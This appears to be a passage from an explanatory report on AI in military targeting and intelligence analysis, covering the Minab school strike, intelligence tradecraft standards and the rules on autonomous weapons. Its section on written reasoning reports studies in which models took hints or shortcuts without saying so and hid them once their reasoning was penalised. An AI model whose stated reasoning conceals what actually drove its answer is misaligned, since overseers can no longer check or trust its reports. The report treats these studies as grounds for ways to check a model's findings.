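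The target database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains it, and Central Command used its data to set the coordinates for the strike. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to MIDB. US staff reviewed the Minab building several times, but nobody updated the record. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Old data was also a problem in Syria, where some target data in the mid-2010s were 10 or 20 years old.

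The New York Times reported that the imagery used for the strike was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. The wall and the play area were already there by then. If that date is right, the image may have shown a separate building with its own entrances, under a label chosen when it was still part of the base. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* notes that reviewers who did not compare newer satellite photographs with older ones would have had little reason to doubt the label. They needed to know when someone had last decided what the building was, as well as the date of the image.

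US doctrine also offers target vetting, a further, optional check in which analysts test the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable, but it is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. A letter of 24 July from Senator Kaine's office (2026) refers to the school's place on "lists of verified targets". An officer who saw the word "verified" might well have assumed that someone had looked at the building recently.

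### What the Pentagon's investigators found

The Pentagon did not publish its review, but officials involved in it spoke to Bloomberg for the September investigation. According to Erfan, they said flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI had contributed to the strike. *Les enquêteurs du Pentagone affirment que l'IA de Palantir est à l'origine*, an article on the French site Developpez.com, identifies the AI as the Maven Smart System and adds that some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible. The headlines of both articles present AI as the cause, which goes further than the findings they describe.

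Earlier reports had mostly cleared the software. In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that a common kind of human error was more likely. Semafor's sources also blamed people. These accounts can be reconciled. If staff copied a wrong record from an old database, the original error was human. If they then assumed the record was correct because the building appeared in Maven, they also relied too much on the software.

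It is still not publicly known how the building got onto the strike list. One of Maven's image models could have marked it, or staff could have brought it in from MIDB. The second is more likely because the database has known errors. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the Pentagon used Maven to identify top-priority targets, so the software could have moved the school up a list that people had drawn up.

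### Why an explanation might have repeated the mistake

Suppose Maven had explained why it presented the building as a target. A faithful and accurate explanation could have been that the DIA's database recorded the building as part of an IRGC naval facility, and that it stood beside other buildings recorded the same way. A commander might have found this more persuasive than a bare marker on a map, and the school would still have been on the list.

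A display of provenance would have been more useful. It could have shown that the classification dated from before the wall went up, that the image was seven years old, and that nobody had revised the record since. Any of these facts would have been a reason to ask for a new image, and Orenstein describes the site as a fixed installation in an area where the US could collect intelligence. But the display could not have included the analyst's 2019 note, because the tool that held the note had no link to the database.

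Users also needed system-level understanding of whether Maven compares a target's record with newer evidence or simply displays it. People could reasonably expect a program that combines so many sources to flag conflicts between them. If it does not, the absence of a warning is not evidence that the sources agree, but a busy officer may take it as a good sign. Kahn and colleagues would call that an error of omission. One sentence in training could prevent it without explaining how a neural network works.

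### The warnings that commanders bypassed

CNN's reporting complicates the argument for provenance, because some of that information did reach senior officers. Three sources told the network that commanders had received messages saying the intelligence was years old and "needed to be re-vetted". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the Pentagon's target-development platform had such alerts built in. Two of CNN's sources said commanders went ahead for "expediency", as they rushed to supply targets for the start of the war.

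A warning about age is easy to dismiss when it applies to many targets, most of which have not changed. In an invented example, 400 of the 1,000 targets on a list carry the warning, and 4 of those 400 have become civilian sites. A commander who ignores the warning will be right 99% of the time. But checking all 400 sites would take only modest effort. If it takes an hour to compare each site with a recent image, 50 analysts could finish in one eight-hour day.

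A commander with troops under fire may not be able to wait a day to check a target, but the United States was planning strikes on fixed buildings to open a war, and the school had been separate from the base for more than nine years. The provenance of the target data could have exposed the error, but only if someone had the time to follow it up and the authority to hold a target back until they had.

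### Staff cuts, pace and poor databases

The staff cuts affected the Pentagon's civilian protection office, which Erfan describes as "gutted". The shortage of targeting specialists predates the cuts. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who led Project Maven and then became the first director of the Pentagon's joint AI centre, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had withered as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. He said he could barely find people for the jobs in 2017. He also said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

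More staff might have helped in the last weeks before the war, when somebody had to re-vet old targets. They would have made less difference in 2019, when an analyst did notice the change but the way the Pentagon had arranged its databases kept the information from getting any further. A second analyst using the same tool would have had the same problem.

The pace of targeting probably made every other weakness worse. According to a later article in Just Security, the first day's 1,000 or more targets were ten times as many as the US could process before Maven. The article also points out that nobody has publicly attributed the strike to an AI error. Planners could have checked a fixed site months earlier, so faster software may not have reduced the time spent on Minab, but it did allow commanders to use a long list of old targets at once. If they could have processed only 100 targets a day,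 they might have left a minor building beside a naval base for later, or never reached it.

The databases look like the most important cause, because the error began there and survived several reviews. They are also the hardest to fix quickly. The decision to bypass the warnings was the last point at which someone could have stopped the strike, and a different decision would have required no new technology.

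### What the United States has acknowledged

President Trump first blamed Iran, then said he was not certain, and then said he would accept the Pentagon's findings (Hürriyet Daily News). By 11 March, unnamed officials had confirmed to reporters that the first inquiry pointed to a US strike and probably to an intelligence error (Washington Post, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). In July, Trump said it was "possible" that old intelligence or a mistake had led to the strike. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site could be AI-generated.

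The fragments are fairly weak evidence. KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence* explains that they looked like parts of a Tomahawk, but nobody could confirm whether they came from the school or from the base next door. The US military's own assessment is much stronger evidence. Cohen reports that within a week of the strike, the military had completed the first two stages of a standard damage review, which indicated that the United States was responsible.

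In the third stage, analysts go through all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. The DIA almost always does this after a noteworthy strike, but by early July the Pentagon had not asked it to. Cohen's sources called the omission unprecedented. They linked it to events a year earlier, when a DIA assessment of US strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claims and the agency's director later lost his job. A US official said instead that an independent investigation had to replace the third stage. That explanation is plausible for the DIA, which had supplied the faulty data and would have been judging its own work.

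The need to keep the results secret from other officers is less clear. The general in charge of the investigation submitted a first version in April, and Central Command kept it. The command also gave only a handful of officers access to the interviews with those involved, although it was still striking Iran and the interviews could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes. The official said the delay was necessary because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps.

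### Questions from Congress

Members of Congress asked in March whether Maven had identified the school as a target and, if so, whether a person had verified it, according to Common Dreams. Few people in Congress could answer those questions themselves. Mike Rogers, who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said he did not know enough about the Pentagon's use of AI to say whether a person was always involved in approving strikes. "I’m not looking for detail like that," he told the news site NOTUS in *House Defense Committee Leaders Don’t Know How AI Is Being Used*.

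In July, three House members from both parties introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that it would require human oversight or approval for lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, and make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a non-AI source. The verification rule would catch many errors by image models. It might not have prevented the strike on the school in Minab, because the obvious source to check was MIDB, which involved no AI and listed the building as military. A requirement for a recent source would have been more relevant.

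The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a House body, held the congressional hearing on 16 September. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), lists five witnesses from human rights groups, research institutes and a university. According to Oliverio, they warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI. The Minab strike supports their warning, since people approved it too. But the list included nobody from the Pentagon or Palantir, so the hearing was unlikely to establish what the people who approved the strike had seen.

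### Mistake, violation or crime

International humanitarian law requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify a target. In a passage quoted in Lawyers, Guns and Money's *Minab Revisited* (2026), Orenstein concludes that failing to keep intelligence current before striking a fixed site was itself a violation. On this view, sincerely believing the database is no defence for the people who approved the strike.

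Whether anyone committed a war crime is more contested, because it depends on what individuals knew and intended. A UN fact-finding mission concluded in September that the United States had committed war crimes, but two legal commentaries found its reasoning weak. Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026) says the mission could have said more to make a convincing case, and Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Amnesty International (2026) had said more cautiously in March that certain failures by the attackers, if confirmed, would amount to recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack.

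The bypassed warnings matter because an officer who approves a strike to save time, knowing that the record is years old, has consciously risked other people's lives, while one who has no reason to doubt the record has made a mistake. But by CNN's account the warnings concerned the age of the target intelligence, and there is no report that they mentioned a school. A prosecutor would have to show who read which message and what information it contained about this site, and the evidence for that is in the files that Central Command restricted.

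Iran may share some responsibility. Lawfire's introduction to a guest post by the lawyer William Boothby, *The 28 February 2026 Minab School Attack* (2026), raises the question of why Iran would put a school beside a military facility. Amnesty called on Iran to move civilians away from such sites where feasible. Neither point would excuse the United States from checking what the building was.

Just Security published a two-part legal analysis by Amann and Dannenbaum in November. *The U.S. Strike on Minab’s Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School* (2026) examines whether the available evidence shows a violation of humanitarian law. *The United States’ Missile Strike on Minab Elementary School Part II* (2026) examines American accountability. Separating the two questions is useful because a state can be responsible for a violation even if no individual is guilty of a crime. In that case, the remedy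 might be an admission, compensation and corrected databases.

### More AI as the remedy

Some targeting experts think the answer is to connect the databases and add more AI. The Decoder gives the example of software that automatically compares each target with a public service such as Google Maps and sends anomalies to a person. After the Los Angeles Times report, the Pentagon announced an initiative in AI agents, which are programs that carry out several steps of a task by themselves. The Decoder describes the initiative as a move in this direction. Palantir has also changed its message to emphasise civilian protection, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026).

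A cross-check of this kind could have identified the school, and would address the main weakness of a general warning about old data. Suppose the software finds a possible school, clinic or shop at 20 of the 400 old targets in the example. Analysts could examine those 20 first, which would take 20 hours instead of the 400 needed for all of them. They would not need to know how the software worked, because they could see features such as a playground for themselves.

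It would also miss some sites. Public maps are incomplete, and an enemy could label a barracks as a school. The larger danger is that people stop checking whatever the software has passed. Suppose that 20 targets on a list have become civilian sites, and that analysts working alone would find 12 of them. Software that finds 10 would be a valuable addition if the analysts carried on as before. With independent errors, the two together would find about 16:

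20 × (1 − 0.4 × 0.5) = 16

If the analysts relied on the software instead, they would find only 10 errors, fewer than they did before the Pentagon bought it. Central Command would need to measure how many known errors the software misses and tell the people who use it.

Commanders already had warnings, and better detection would not have changed what they did with them. The Pentagon could make a warning harder to bypass by keeping an old target off the strike list until a named analyst has compared it with a recent image. This would slow strikes somewhat at the start of a war, and commanders would probably want an exception for emergencies. Each use of the exception would at least leave a record of who decided to skip the comparison.

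## Intelligence assessments made with language models

One recent photograph could have shown that the building in Minab was a school. An assessment of whether a neighbouring country is about to attack is much harder to check, because it is an argument, built from many incomplete reports, about something that hasn't happened yet. Intelligence agencies have begun to draft such assessments with language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text and answer in ordinary prose.

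### Why analysts have to show their reasoning

Unlike most people who use a language model, an intelligence analyst has to give others good grounds for believing its answer, as well as deciding whether to believe it. *AI and expertise*, Martin's essay in the CIA's journal, describes intelligence as a form of delegation. Decision-makers can't attend a foreign government's meetings or watch its missile sites, so they rely on an intelligence service to observe and interpret them. If the analyst hands part of that work to a model, the decision-maker depends on both the analyst and the model, and usually has only the written assessment to judge them by.

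The National Intelligence University traces the American rules for intelligence reports to the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring evaluations of these reports, including whether they expressed uncertainty properly.

Good test results can't easily replace reasons for a language model's intelligence assessment. *Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) considers a pre-emptive strike based on an AI system's reading of an enemy's troop movements. It calls such a reading nearly impossible to falsify, since nobody can know what would have happened without the strike. An agency could score a model on smaller questions with clear outcomes, such as whether an election will take place on time, but a good record on those questions is weak evidence of how well the model can predict a war.

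Assessments also have to stand up to criticism years later. The CIA (2026) announced in February that its director had ordered the retraction or substantial revision of 19 reports. A presidential advisory board had picked them out of hundreds from the previous decade, and the agency agreed that they fell short of its standards for political independence and tradecraft (sound method). One dated from January 2015. The announcement did not concern AI, but anyone who reviews an AI-assisted assessment after 11 years will need the sources and reasoning in writing, because by then the analyst may have retired and the model may no longer exist.

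### One finding and four standards

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) oversees the US intelligence agencies. Its Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), sets nine tradecraft standards for everything the agencies' analysts publish. Four cover source quality, uncertainty, assumptions and alternative explanations.

Suppose an analyst gives a language model 400 reports on a neighbouring army and asks whether its 4th Brigade is about to move to the border. The model replies that the brigade will very likely move within two weeks (high confidence), and that three reports confirm fuel is arriving for the move.

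| Standard | Where the finding fails | What would meet the standard |
|---|---|---|
| **Source quality** | All three reports repeat one railway worker's story, and one is eight months old | A statement that there is one source, how he knows, and when he last saw the fuel trains |
| **Uncertainty** | It combines a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence and explains neither | A likelihood in one sentence and, in another, low confidence because everything depends on one man |
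| **Assumptions** | It treats the purpose of the fuel as a reported fact | An open assumption that the fuel is for a move, and what follows if it isn't |
| **Alternatives** | It mentions none | A comparison with winter stockpiling or an exercise, and what evidence would settle the matter |

The rule about separate sentences matters because likelihood and confidence are different things. In the directive, "very likely" means that an event has a probability of 80% to 95%. Confidence describes how good the basis for that judgement is. A reader who sees "very likely (high confidence)" may think the second phrase repeats the first, and miss that a single railway worker is the source for both.

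A model's "very likely", like a percentage score, can only be checked against past outcomes. If the events it described this way happened 60% of the time, the directive's term for them is "likely". The National Intelligence University notes that the 2007 version of the directive did not define confidence levels, so analysts used them inconsistently. A model trained on old reports could learn the same inconsistency.

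Alternatives are the easiest of the four for a language model to supply, and perhaps also the easiest for it to get wrong. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), another article in the CIA's journal, warns that models produce many convincing but wrong hypotheses. A list of ten possible reasons for the fuel deliveries would only give the reader more work. The directive asks analysts to assess plausible alternatives and name signs that would make them more or less likely. For example, bridging equipment and field hospitals heading for the border would point to a real move, whereas fuel alone fits winter stockpiling just as well.

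With a better prompt, a current model would probably write everything in the right-hand column within seconds. The text would look like good tradecraft, but it wouldn't show whether the model had considered the alternatives before reaching its answer or added them afterwards. Human analysts also add alternatives afterwards, and people's accounts of their own reasons are often unreliable, as Kovite's examples showed. The directive therefore calls for a justification, meaning supporting evidence that others can check.

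How the model actually produced its answer matters much less if a reader can check the whole justification. But no reader will check all 400 reports, so the reader has to trust that the model's selection of which ones to mention was fair. If the selection favoured one side for some hidden reason, the conclusion could be wrong even if every sentence in the assessment were true.

### What senior British officials wanted to know

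In Britain, Lord Butler's 2004 review drew similar lessons from the Iraq war, finding that several key judgements about Iraq had not reflected the limits of the intelligence behind them. Almost 20 years later, the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for the government, and the signals intelligence agency GCHQ commissioned a study of how to present AI-based findings to ministers and senior officials. The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS), part of the Alan Turing Institute, carried it out.

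*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials. In a later exercise, 16 senior officials had to respond to an imaginary threat to an election using findings from a fictitious AI classifier.

The officials questioned the AI findings much more closely than they normally question other intelligence. All of them were uncomfortable with results that nobody could interpret, and they wanted confirmation from sources that people could understand. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to work out why. Most would have used the findings to start an inquiry, but not as the sole grounds for drastic action.

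Only a minority of the officials asked for technical details, such as how the developers had trained and tested the model. These officials led the discussion, and others dropped out of parts of it. One participant, who said "I know so little about AI", did not feel confident enough to make a decision. Technical explanations meant to help decision-makers can therefore shift influence towards the people who understand them, who may not be the ones who know most about elections.

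The exercise was small, and the officials knew that researchers were watching them. No comparison group received the same findings from a human source, so the study can't show whether the extra suspicion was excessive. The work ended in January 2024, and the exercise used a classifier, not a language model. Hughes and colleagues expect officials to ask for less reassurance as they get used to AI, which may well happen, but familiarity wouldn't make a system more accurate.

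Hughes and colleagues recommend presenting technical information in layers. Anyone should be able to understand the main assessment, with details of the system's performance available on request. Officials could have a short expert briefing before a high-stakes meeting. The researchers also want standard wording for the limits of AI findings, training for analysts and decision-makers, and formal accreditation of the systems.

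Under their scheme, the analyst sees a full set of error rates and information about the training data, and reduces this to two measures, how accurate the model is and how consistent it has been over time. These become a single rating, which helps determine the wording of the assessment. However, a middling rating could describe a model that has always been fairly accurate or one that used to be excellent and has recently got worse. In the second case, somebody should find out what has changed before relying on the model, but an official who sees only the rating wouldn't know to ask.

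Hughes and colleagues don't think every use of AI needs a label. Labels on trivial uses would overload readers, and details about a tool could lead readers to give its findings too much weight. Hughes and colleagues leave the threshold for disclosure to future guidance. A sensible threshold would require disclosure whenever an AI error could overturn the judgement.

According to the study, refusing to use a tool that could find important reports among thousands might also breach British standards. The standards require comprehensive coverage, and analysts already leave out sources they have no time to read. However, checking everything the tool produces by hand could use up the time it saved.

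### Labels and AI co-workers

The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) labels its fully automated products "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence), according to Breaking Defense's *‘No human hands’*. ExecutiveGov dates the practice to June 2025. Vice Admiral Whitworth, then the agency's director, said commanders and the president needed to know when no human had touched a product so that they could ask further questions.

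The label also shows whether software interpreted the image or only distributed the product. Automatic distribution adds little risk of a wrong conclusion, but if software interpreted the image, perhaps no person has looked at it. Readers could not distinguish the two cases if the label were a single word such as "AI".

Whitworth's successor, Lieutenant General Michele Bredenkamp, said in May 2026 that the agency was finalising a plan to become an "AI first" organisation. According to Breaking Defense's *AI ‘blueprint’ coming soon to NGA to help ‘operationalize’ GEOINT* (2026), she promised to keep humans in the loop "on decisions that matter the most". But somebody has to identify those decisions in advance, and they probably wouldn't have included a routine review of a minor building beside an Iranian naval base.

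In April 2026, the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency had run more than 300 AI projects the year before and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026) describes the report as written with no human involvement. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) doesn't make that claim, so people may have chosen the question or checked the result.

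Ellis said that AI "coworkers" would help analysts draft key judgements, edit their text and compare drafts with tradecraft standards. The comparison could be very useful because software can easily spot a missing date or a sentence that mixes likelihood with confidence. Drafting key judgements is riskier. Ellis promised the software "won't do the thinking for our analysts", but key judgements are the conclusions of an assessment, and an analyst who starts from a draft has already seen one answer. Hughes and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to the first finding they see, even when later analysis points the other way. The CIA could reduce this risk by having analysts write their own judgement before they open the draft.

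An assessment that a model drafted and an analyst revised is also hard to label. The NGA's notice covers products that no human touched. If the CIA put "drafted with AI" on everything its new software helped to write, the label would soon appear on most reports and readers would stop noticing it. Marking which judgements came from the model and how the analyst checked them would be more informative.

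Any harm from these tools may take a long time to show. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that systems which reward speed and readability can gradually make deeper understanding harder to sustain, and that this rarely causes an immediate error. An agency that only counted mistakes might therefore miss the problem.

The CIA is also buying technology much faster. *Director Ratcliffe Delivers Remarks at Amazon web services summit* (2026) is the text of a June speech in which John Ratcliffe said that a purchase and its security assessment could previously take three years or more. The goal is now six months for most purchases. He said the agency would take "smart risks" with AI, but that good intelligence would always need human judgement. Faster buying gives analysts better models, but the agency has no record of how each new model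 performs in its own work.

Less is public about British practice. Semafor reports that MI6 was already using AI in 2024. The heads of GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Committee wrote in their foreword to the CETaS study that AI was not new to GCHQ or the assessment community. Hughes and colleagues could not discuss in an unclassified report how widely AI was used.

Much of the American evidence is secret too. The DoW Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, announced that it would check which of its earlier recommendations remain open in a memo titled *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026). Two of the reports the memo covers, on the NGA's integration of Maven and on language technology in the defence intelligence agencies, are classified.

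### Whether written reasoning shows the real basis

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. For the brigade, this text might list the fuel reports, rule out an exercise and conclude that a move is very likely. The model generates the reasoning in the same way as the answer, and like a saliency map, it can look convincingly like the record an analyst needs without showing what produced the result.

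In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. The researchers looked at cases where a model chose the hinted answer only when it saw the hint. After allowing for answers that changed by chance, they could be fairly sure that the hint had caused the switch, so a faithful account would have mentioned it. Claude's reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and R1's in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint also tended to be longer, so a detailed account may still be incomplete.

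An analyst who tells a model that headquarters expects the brigade to move has given it a similar hint. The model may agree because of the hint but cite the fuel reports as its reason. If headquarters then uses the assessment to support its view, it is treating its own opinion as new evidence.

Written reasoning is still worth reading because a bad reason in it is a clear warning, but finding none is much less informative. Suppose a model bases 40 out of 100 assessments on what the analyst seemed to expect, and its reasoning reveals this in 10 of those 40. Of the other 90 assessments, 30 would still be affected, so finding no bad reason would lower the risk only from 40% to 33%.

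Both models in the test are now old, and a model can use a simple hint without working anything out. Written reasoning should be more revealing when a problem is so hard that the model needs to write down intermediate steps to solve it. However, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that the most advanced models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. They have also become better at controlling what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute nevertheless concluded that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

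Training can make written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what models write in their reasoning.

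An intelligence agency training its own model might mark down any reasoning that cites the analyst's expectations, hoping to stop the model from following them. The model might instead learn to follow them without mentioning them. Grading only the finished assessment would be safer.

### Three ways to check a finding

Since a model's own account may be incomplete, analysts need other ways to check its findings.

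| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| **Links to sources** | A cited report that is old, weak or doesn't support the claim | Contrary reports that the model left out |
| **Independent re-derivation** | A conclusion that someone else wouldn't draw from the same evidence | Errors that both attempts share |
| **Tools that read internal activity** | A reason for the answer that the model's text leaves out | Anything the tool misreads or can't detect |

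US rules already require much of the first check. ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products* requires a numbered reference wherever a judgement in an assessment depends on a source, with enough detail for readers to find and retrieve that source. The reference should lead to the most original usable source, so citing a model's summary of a report is not enough. Analysts who open the three fuel reports would find the same railway worker in all of them within minutes, without needing to know how the model works.

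Some readers lack the clearance to open a linked source and have to rely on a description of it. A link may also lead to another machine's output. If an assessment cites an automated image report and a second document based on that report, a reader may mistake them for two independent sources. The NGA's label would help here if later documents kept it.

The biggest weakness is that links show only what the model chose to cite. In the example, 397 reports remain. Suppose 20 of them point the other way, perhaps because they mention that many of the brigade's soldiers have gone on leave. At five minutes each, reading all 397 would take about 33 hours. But an analyst could read 30 of them at random in two and a half hours, and the chance of finding at least one of the 20 would be

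1 − (377/397 × 376/396 × … × 348/368) ≈ 0.80

An 80% chance of finding a report that disagrees is worth an afternoon's random reading. The chance would be lower if only one or two reports disagreed. Random reading also can't find anything that never reached the model, just as the 2019 note about the Minab school never reached the target database.

In an independent re-derivation, a second analyst works from the same reports without seeing the model's answer. This is slow, but it can expose bias in the model's selection of evidence because the second analyst makes a new selection. Using a different model instead of an analyst would be quicker, but separately developed models can share errors. Neither method would reveal that a source had lied, because both rely on the same reports.

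An analyst can run a quicker test, based on Anthropic's method, by asking the same model the same question many times and mentioning what headquarters expects in only some of the runs. If the model predicts a move in 18 of 20 runs with the expectation and 8 of 20 without it, mentioning the expectation has a large effect on the prediction. The test takes minutes and needs no access to the model's internals, but it can detect only the influences that the analyst thinks to vary.

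The third option is to look for the real basis inside the model. According to Lindsey's announcement, Anthropic's interpretability team has had more success translating a model's internal activity into text than explaining networks completely, and the company already uses monitors based on such tools. In the brigade's case, such a tool might show that the model was tracking what the analyst wanted to hear. But the team doesn't yet consider the tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The translation is itself an explanation that could be wrong, so an agency would need to test the tool on cases where it already knows the answer, such as those where it has planted a hint.

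Agencies would also need access to the model's internal activity, which a supplier might not give them. Ellis wants the CIA to use several suppliers so that no single company can restrict its use of AI. That is a reasonable aim, but the agency would then need a tool that works on each supplier's models.

For now, source links and a random sample of the uncited reports seem to be the best routine check. A second analyst is worth the extra time when leaders might go to war based on the answer.

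### Keeping a record for later reviewers

*After the Intelligence Cycle*, from the national security news site The Cipher Brief, suggests that AI could also improve the record of analysts' work. It points out that finished assessments usually leave out the most important steps, such as the alternatives analysts considered and their doubts about sources. With well-designed AI tools, analysts could record each step in a log that others can search and audit.

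Such a log would be more reliable as a record of what the model and the analyst did than of why the model preferred one hypothesis. Ordinary software can record which reports the model opened, what it searched for and exactly what the analyst asked, so a reviewer could discover that the analyst had mentioned headquarters' view, or that the model never opened the reports about soldiers on leave. The log would also contain the model's explanation for its preference, but that explanation may still not reflect how the model reached it.

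Agencies also need to keep the log for a long time. ODNI requires them to keep a record of short-lived sources that an assessment cites, such as chat transcripts, for at least one year. For assessments with a set period of validity, they must keep source information for that period or five years, whichever is shorter. The oldest report named in the CIA's 2026 retractions was 11 years old. Asking the model again after that long would reveal little about its original answer, because the supplier may have withdrawn the model, and even the same model can give a different answer the next day. Agencies already have to keep the assessment as a document of record, and they could keep the log with it for the same length of time.

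## What laws and military rules require operators to understand

American intelligence analysts must cite the source of each judgement in enough detail for a reader to look it up. The rules on military AI are much vaguer about what people must know before they act on a machine's output. Most require "appropriate" or "sufficient" understanding and leave each armed force to decide how much that is.

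### National and allied rules

The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon order on autonomy in weapon systems issued in 2012 and rewritten in January 2023. In June 2026, a Senate committee proposed writing the 2023 version's review process into law. Under the directive, designers must allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Brennan Center's *The Military's Use of AI, Explained* (2026) notes that the directive does not ban weapons that find and attack targets without human involvement. Senior officials must review such weapons first, and a human decision about where and how to use one may be enough for it to pass. Operator-supervised defensive systems such as Patriot are exempt from this review.

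Some less well-known parts of the directive set more specific requirements for understanding. The controls must be "readily understandable to trained operators", and training must teach operators and commanders what the system's autonomy can and cannot do in realistic conditions. The officer who ordered Patriot's launchers to "ready" in 2003 lacked this system-level understanding.

In 2020 the Pentagon adopted five ethical principles for AI, including that it should be "traceable". Relevant personnel must have an "appropriate understanding of the technology, development processes, and operational methods", and auditors must be able to examine the data sources, design procedures and documentation. "Traceable" here refers to how developers built the system, so the principle does not ensure that an analyst can trace an individual answer. For example, the records could show that a network had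 learned from pictures taken in a single season, but not why it marked a particular building.

Britain's JSP 936, which the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024, goes slightly further. It puts into practice an earlier British principle that relevant individuals must appropriately understand AI-enabled systems "and their outputs". That wording could cover explanations of individual outputs, but a project team could also argue that an analyst understands an output well enough after learning how often outputs of that kind are wrong.

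NATO's 2021 AI strategy includes the principle of "Explainability and Traceability", under which military AI must be "appropriately understandable and transparent". Scott Sullivan, writing for the Lieber Institute, observes that NATO's revised strategy recommits to its principles but sets no goals for explainability. He sees the same retreat in the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023. The declaration requires transparent and auditable methods and documentation but does not mention explaining a model's output.

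In a clause that Kahn and colleagues quote, the declaration says states should train the people who use or approve military AI so that they "sufficiently understand the capabilities and limitations of those systems" and can avoid automation bias. Unlike the American directive, the clause covers every military use of AI, including software that only advises. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed the declaration by October 2024.

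| Text | What people must understand | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | The system as a whole, and its controls | Yes, within the Pentagon, which can change it |
| Pentagon's "traceable" principle | The system as a whole, and how developers built it | As internal policy |
| Britain's JSP 936 | The system as a whole, and possibly individual outputs | Yes, within the Ministry of Defence |
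| NATO's principle | Unclear, though the name suggests individual outputs | As a political commitment |
| Political Declaration | The system as a whole | No |
| Draft text of the Geneva talks | The system as a whole | No, and states have not decided whether it ever will |

None of these texts clearly entitles an operator to a case-level explanation, which may be wise because such explanations often mislead. Their vagueness about system-level understanding is harder to defend. A word like "appropriate" allows for the different things that people in different jobs need to know, but an armed force can hardly fail such a standard until someone turns it into a test. For example, before a unit uses a program that marks buildings, its commander could be required to show sufficient understanding by stating the program's error rate in that kind of terrain to within ten percentage points and naming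 the conditions in which it performs worst.

### The Geneva talks

States have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than ten years under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) has been drafting elements of a possible agreement. The 18 December version of the group's *Rolling text* (2025) would have states use testing, guidance and training to ensure that people understand a weapon's capabilities and limitations. Stop Killer Robots, a campaign group, welcomed these measures in its *Statement on Box V* (2026) because they contribute to users' "functional understanding", which it considers a key part of meaningful human control.

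The drafters also argued over how predictable a weapon must be. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained a change that would require a weapon's effects to be predictable as well as its operation. An operator who knows exactly how a drone will search an area and which vehicles it will attack may still be unable to predict its effects, because a bus could drive past at the moment of impact. In another UN transcript, a delegation welcomed the addition of "predictability, explainability and traceability". With unsupervised weapons, explainability would mostly help the people who test them beforehand or investigate afterwards.

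Where a duty appears in the text can matter as much as its wording. *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1* (Acheson, 2026) describes changes to the draft, discussed at a January consultation, that moved human judgement and control from the part restating existing law to the part setting specific obligations for these weapons. A state that considers existing law sufficient can accept a restatement without changing anything, whereas a specific obligation would give other states a commitment to hold it to.

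The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and technological components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with lethal results and without operator intervention. The ICRC (2026) had called the definition workable and urged states not to weaken it.

The convention's review conference in November had to decide how to act on the report. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that on 21 November the conference failed to agree on negotiating a binding treaty. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The conference instead gave the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft an instrument. States will decide only at the end of that period whether it becomes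 a binding protocol or a voluntary framework.

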